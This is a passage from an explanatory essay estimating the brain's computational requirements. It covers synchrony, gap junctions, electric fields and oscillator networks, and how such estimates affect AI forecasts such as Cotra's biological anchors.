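However, Hansel and colleagues also proposed an improved algorithm, which estimates when the voltage crossed the threshold by drawing a straight line between its values at the start and end of the step. Suppose a neuron is 0.3 millivolts below threshold at the start of a 0.1-millisecond step and 0.7 above it at the end. The algorithm puts the spike 0.03 milliseconds into the step, then corrects the reset voltage for the remaining 0.07. This takes extra computation only when a neuron fires. At one spike per second and 10 extra FLOPs per spike, it would add 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. If the correction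 made steps of 0.1 milliseconds accurate enough, the total would fall from 5e17 to about 5e15 FLOP/s.

Coarser time steps may be good enough for many tasks. Chris Eliasmith typically uses steps of 1 millisecond, and his simulations of spiking neurons can recognise numbers and predict sequences. Under the task-performance standard, an error in synchrony matters only if it makes the outputs worse.

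### Gap junctions

A model with only chemical synapses would miss any synchrony that depends on gap junctions. Current flows through a gap junction whenever the two cells' voltages differ, whether or not either cell fires. Eliasmith suggested modelling it as a connection that updates at every time step. With millisecond steps, it would update 1,000 times per second, while an average chemical synapse receives at most about one spike per second. Carlsmith points out that gap junctions would therefore have to be about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses to avoid dominating the total computation.

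That would mean 1e11 to 1e12 gap junctions, or one to ten for every neuron. Each update takes about four FLOPs: one to find the voltage difference, one to multiply it by the strength of the connection, and two to adjust the cells' voltages. With steps of 1 millisecond, the total is 4e14 to 4e15 FLOP/s. Gap junctions can pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, so an accurate model might need steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which would raise the total to between 4e15 and 4e16 FLOP/s. Including gap junctions could raise a low estimate substantially, but their total would still fit under 1e17 FLOP/s.

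Some features of gap junctions might reduce the computation needed to model them. Barak Pearlmutter, another of the experts, expected them to be easy to model because they are roughly linear and involve no delays. Marblestone noted that the coupling is sometimes so fast that modellers treat the connected cells as one neuron. However, Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm's nervous system, thought gap junctions could contribute to nearly chaotic dynamics, which might take more computation. Carlsmith doubts they would add substantially to the total, but says this is mainly because experts seem to treat their role as minor.

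### Electric fields

Ephaptic effects are the clearest exception to the emergence argument, because a network of spikes and synapses doesn't include electric fields. Chiang and colleagues (2019) cut hippocampal tissue in two, which ruled out chemical synapses and gap junctions between the pieces. A slow wave of activity still crossed the cut, but cancelling the electric field blocked it. They suggested that fields might also explain some slow oscillations in living brains.

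The effect on any one neuron is small. In experiments by Anastassiou and colleagues (2011), fields changed the voltage of neurons by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron is typically about 15 millivolts below threshold. But even a change this small can affect when a neuron fires if it is already close to threshold. If its voltage were rising by 1 millivolt per millisecond, an extra 0.5 millivolts would make it fire half a millisecond earlier. Anastassiou and colleagues found that these weak fields could strongly influence when neurons fired, particularly when the fields changed slowly.

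*Decoupling Measurements and Processes*, by van Bree, Levenstein and colleagues, makes a more recent case for fields. It distinguishes the field potential, a recording that can't cause anything in the brain, from the electric field it measures. The paper tentatively concludes that fields do affect neurons. Making a quiet neuron fire takes a field of 20 to 100 volts per metre, but applied fields of 0.5 volts per metre can change the timing of spikes. Slow waves in the cortex produce fields of about 1 to 2 volts per metre, and some healthy activity in the hippocampus produces 2 to 20.

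The brain's own fields are strong enough to shift spikes, at least under experimental conditions. It is less clear whether these shifts matter for behaviour. Van Bree and colleagues acknowledge that applying a field disturbs the brain's natural activity, and much of their evidence about natural fields comes from simulations. In a living brain, constant synaptic input might also mask such small effects. Zador thought ephaptic communication was very unlikely to be important to how the brain processes information.

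How much computation fields add depends mostly on how finely a model has to divide the space between cells. The brain's volume of about 1.5 litres divides into 1.5e9 cubes with sides of 0.1 millimetres. If each cube took 100 FLOPs per millisecond, the total would be 1.5e14 FLOP/s. Cubes with sides of 0.01 millimetres would take 1.5e17 FLOP/s, which is more than the top of the range. The coarser grid seems more plausible, because the fields come from many cells at once and affect neighbouring neurons in similar ways. Marblestone said that before expecting fields to raise the estimates massively, he would want to know whether they could support the kind of combinations that synapses can.

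## If rhythms had to be modelled explicitly, how much would estimates and forecasts change?

The best argument that the estimates miss something large is that synchrony is a relation between neurons, and there are far more pairs of neurons than neurons. N neurons form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1e11 neurons form about 5e21 pairs. Checking every pair once per cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm would take 2e23 operations per second, two million times the top of Carlsmith's range.

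However, the phases of N neurons determine all the differences between them. If three neurons have phases of 10°, 50° and 120°, the differences are 40°, 70° and 110°. A simulation that stores 1e11 phases already contains all 5e21 pairwise differences.

If two neurons fire in step and no other cell responds to the coincidence, their synchrony can't change behaviour. A cell that does respond usually does so because both spikes reach it through synapses, which the estimates already count. A neuron that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold detects coincidences with one addition per spike, without comparing the spikes in pairs. In principle, a neuron could treat each pair of its inputs differently, and one with 10,000 synapses has about 50 million pairs. Modelling this would take a lot of computation, but the need for it would depend on how single neurons combine their inputs, with or without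 rhythms.

The standard mathematical model of synchronisation, the Kuramoto model, shows where the cost comes from. Each oscillator's phase θ changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ωᵢ is its natural frequency and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from oscillator j. Unconnected pairs have a strength of zero, so a program can skip them. Even if every oscillator influenced every other equally, the program wouldn't have to go through the pairs. Since sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) equals sin θⱼ cos θᵢ − cos θⱼ sin θᵢ, it could add up all the sines and all the cosines once, then use the two totals for every oscillator. The number of pairs would set the cost only if each pair had its own connection strength, and the brain has at most about 1e15 synapses.

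### The cost of giving every signal a phase

Adding phase explicitly would make most sense in a model that keeps only firing rates, because a simulation of spikes already includes their timing. The usual method is to replace each signal with a complex number, which has two parts and can be drawn as an arrow whose length gives the signal's strength and whose angle gives its phase.

The basic step in an artificial network is to multiply a signal by a weight and add the result to a running total, which takes 2 operations. With complex numbers, the multiplication is

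(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

That takes four multiplications, one subtraction and one addition. Adding the result to a complex total takes two more additions, so the step takes 8 operations instead of 2. If the weight changes the signal's strength but not its phase, the step takes 4.

A factor of 4 would move Carlsmith's range from 1e13–1e17 to 4e13–4e17 FLOP/s. This is only a rough guide, because his low figure counts a spike as a single addition, so using 8 operations instead would raise it eightfold. His high figure of 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse is already enough to cover 8 operations.

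Most model oscillators also need two state variables, where an ordinary unit needs one, just as predicting a pendulum's motion requires its speed as well as its position. Some need only one. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025), for example, uses Kuramoto neurons, whose state is a single phase. Any extra state variable belongs to the neuron, so the memory and computation it requires grow with the number of neurons rather than the number of synapses.

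### Networks built from oscillators

Effenberger, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*, tested whether oscillation helps a network to compute. Wolf Singer is one of the authors. It is very hard to disrupt rhythms in a living brain without disturbing anything else, so they simulated networks in which every unit behaves like a weight on a spring that gradually loses energy. They call these harmonic oscillator recurrent networks, or HORNs. At each time step, a unit updates its velocity y and then its position x:

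y(t+1) = y(t) + α tanh(input) − 2γ y(t) − ω² x(t)

x(t+1) = x(t) + y(t+1)

Here ω is the unit's natural frequency, γ is its damping and α is how strongly it responds to input. The tanh function limits the input to between −1 and 1. The input combines the outside signal with the weighted velocities of the other units and some feedback from the unit itself. Raising γ above ω stops a unit from oscillating and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, which allows a clean comparison between units that oscillate and units that don't.

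Modelling each unit as an oscillator adds little computation. In a network of n units, the weighted inputs take about 2n² operations per step, the same as in an ordinary recurrent network, in which units feed back to one another. The oscillator terms add roughly 10 operations per unit. For 94 units, that is 940 operations on top of about 17,700, or 5% more. For units with thousands of inputs each, the increase would be well under 1%.

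The brain comparison is less favourable, because synapses need computation only when spikes arrive. Ten operations per neuron per millisecond would come to 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Izhikevich's spiking model needs about the same amount of computation and already oscillates, so a simulation that used it wouldn't need to add these operations. Effenberger and colleagues also intend a unit to represent mainly a small circuit rather than a single neuron. With 100 neurons per unit, the total would be 1e13 FLOP/s.

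They trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits from a series of 784 brightness values, one for each pixel. They also used a harder version with the pixels shuffled, a spoken-digit task and a time-series prediction task. The comparison networks included leaky integrators, whose activity decays without oscillating, and two widely used designs, LSTM and GRU, which have gates that control what they remember. With about 10,000 parameters, a HORN had 94 units, a GRU had 54 and an LSTM had 47. A network uses each weight about once per step, so networks with equal parameter counts do roughly equal amounts of computation.

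The HORNs learned faster, tolerated more noise and were more accurate for their size, especially when they were small. Their accuracy fell when the damping was high enough to stop the oscillation. On these tasks, explicit oscillation therefore reduced the computation needed to reach a given accuracy. If the same were true of brains, a machine without rhythms might need more operations than a brain does, but modelling the rhythms would still take little computation.

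There are reasons not to read too much into this. The oscillators suited the test because their best natural frequency, about one cycle every 28 steps, matched how often a vertical stroke recurs when a program reads a 28-pixel-wide image row by row. However, networks with a mixture of frequencies did about as well without this tuning. Some leaky integrators also did well once their settings were optimised. Effenberger and colleagues attribute part of the HORNs' advantage to the way each state carries over into the next, which stabilises training. Leaky integrators share this feature. Training also made uniform HORNs less synchronised overall, replacing a single shared rhythm with more complex patterns that depended on the stimulus.

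Effenberger and colleagues conclude that brains are likely to exploit oscillation. A 2025 press release from the Ernst Strüngmann Institute, *Researchers discover novel computational principle based on oscillatory brain dynamics*, goes further, describing "compelling evidence" that rhythms play a crucial role. The paper's wording is easier to defend because the experiment was not done on brains.

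Oscillating units may help a network for a reason other than oscillation. A damped oscillator has a fast variable and a slow one, and the slow one could help the network remember earlier inputs whether or not the unit oscillates. *Conductance-based reversal potentials in spiking recurrent neural networks enhance energy efficiency* describes a change to the model synapses that cut the share of oscillating units in a one-layer network from 0.85 to 0.26. Performance and energy efficiency both improved.

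Hardware could also produce the oscillations physically. In *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network*, Carvalho, Ulmann and colleagues (2025) transferred a trained four-unit HORN to analog circuits, whose voltages oscillate. The circuits mostly reproduced the digital model's activity, but their classifications agreed with the model's only 28.39% of the time, because the final step relied on more precision than the circuits had. Retraining that step restored the accuracy. Such hardware might save energy, but it isn't evidence that a digital computer needs many operations to imitate the oscillations.

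Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built a network closer to binding by synchrony. Each unit is a rotating arrow of fixed length, and connected units pull one another into or out of alignment through "Kuramoto updates". Units that respond to the same object tend to align, so the network can separate the objects in an image without anyone labelling them. On all five sets of synthetic images, it did this better than otherwise similar networks without Kuramoto updates. On the most complex set, it scored 88.5 out of 100 on a measure of how well it grouped the pixels of each object. The best rival, which scored 92.9, used "slots", separate compartments that each represent one object. An artificial network can therefore bind features through synchrony, but it can also do so with slots.

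Miyato and colleagues also tested the network on Sudoku puzzles with fewer given digits than those it had trained on. Letting it run for more steps raised its accuracy from 17% to 52%, compared with 14% to 34% for a version without oscillators. It reached its best accuracy, 89.5%, by running for 128 steps from each of 4,096 random starting states and keeping the answer whose oscillators best fitted their connections. That took about 524,000 steps per puzzle, or 33,000 times the 16 used in training. Almost all of this extra computation went into searching for a better answer rather than representing phase.

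*Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) describes a more recent design that uses oscillators with both a phase and a strength, and learns without backpropagation, which most networks rely on. Changing the connections while the network runs can push all the oscillators into step, which destroys the differences that carry information. Separating a "wake" stage, when the network marks connections for change, from a "sleep" stage, when it makes the changes, extended the range of stable learning by 67%. Replaying past experience raised success in a maze by 45.5 percentage points, but this result measures the benefit of replay rather than of oscillation. Trappe describes the experiments as small-scale and not meant to compete with large AI systems.

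These networks show that oscillators can compute and sometimes learn more efficiently. None of these comparisons comes close to showing that rhythms are necessary. That would require a task that networks without rhythms can't do, or can do only with far more resources, however well designed they are.

### How forecasts use the brain figure

The best-known forecast that depends on brain compute is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which draws on the analysis by Carlsmith, then her colleague at Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, roughly one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

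Cotra took 1e15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, or 1e16 FLOPs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. Running a model is much cheaper than training one, so she then needed to estimate the cost of training. For three of her six anchors, the calculation was:

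Training FLOPs = FLOPs per subjective second × subjective seconds per training example × number of examples

The three anchors differ in how long a model must act before it gets feedback on its performance, from seconds to years. The other three use the computation in a human lifetime, the information in the genome and the computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolution. Her median was about 1e28 FLOPs for the lifetime anchor and about 1e41 for the evolution anchor, a gap of 13 orders of magnitude. She also gave a 10% chance that all six were too low. A factor of 4 is 0.6 of an order of magnitude, so it would be very small compared with this uncertainty.

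The number of years a factor represents is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of annual growth in compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of resources, estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. At that rate, a factor of 4 is two doublings, or about 1.5 years. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond rather than about once a second, the factor could be 1,000, which is about ten doublings, or 7.5 years.

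This assumes that training compute rises in proportion to brain compute, that growth stays constant, and that the largest training runs grow as fast as new capacity. The last assumption is doubtful, because most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Better algorithms shorten the delay further, because they get more out of the same chips. AI forecasters combine this improvement with the growth in hardware and call the result effective compute.

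| Measure | Growth per year | Delay from a factor of 4 | Delay from a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity added each quarter | 2.5× | 1.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 0.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Effective compute, including better algorithms | 10.7× | 0.6 years | 2.9 years |

The delays could also be twice as long as those in the table. If a model that did more computation per second also had more parameters, and needed proportionally more examples to train them, a factor of 4 in brain compute would become a factor of 16 in training compute.

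The 10.7 comes from Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026. Cotra's median date was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022. Alexander thinks even 2043 now looks late. He traces the error mainly to algorithms, which Cotra assumed would improve by about 30% a year. The later figure was about 200%, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied. The gap grows to a factor of 4 in about 15 months and more than 200 in five years. When John Crox put updated growth figures into a later model that built on Cotra's, its estimate for human-level AI moved to 2030.

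Alexander thinks the brain anchor itself held up fairly well, though he says this may have been luck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and early critic of the forecast, didn't trust the anchors at all and expected new methods to make them irrelevant. If he was right, correcting the brain figure for rhythms wouldn't make the forecast more reliable. On either view, a factor of 4 for phase wouldn't make the forecast wrong.

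### What current AI shows

The leading AI systems don't have spikes or brain-like rhythms, so such rhythms aren't necessary for the tasks these systems can do. Many language models mark word order with rotations, which are a kind of phase, but they compute them with ordinary arithmetic. The leading systems are the most direct evidence about task performance, the standard Carlsmith uses. By February 2026, according to Alexander, AI could do many tasks that take people hours and was close to doing some that take a day.

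In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. These models lack rhythms, but they also lack many other things that brains have, such as bodies, years of experience and continuous learning, so their failures are only weak evidence that rhythms matter.

The success of these models also doesn't show how much computation the brain does. At two operations per parameter, a model that uses 1e11 parameters for each token (piece of a word) would need 1e13 FLOP/s to run at 50 tokens a second, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The brain might use far more because it also controls a body and processes vision, or because it evolved a less efficient way to do the same work.

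The brain figure matters most when comparing how much computation brains and AI models use to learn. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 1e24 FLOPs in its first 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took about 5e26 FLOPs, or 500 times as many. The HORN results make it reasonable to ask whether rhythms help the brain learn with less computation, though evolution also gave it a head start. But at 1e18 FLOP/s, the brain would perform about 1e27 FLOPs in those 30 years, twice as many as Grok 4's training took, so there would be no such advantage to explain.
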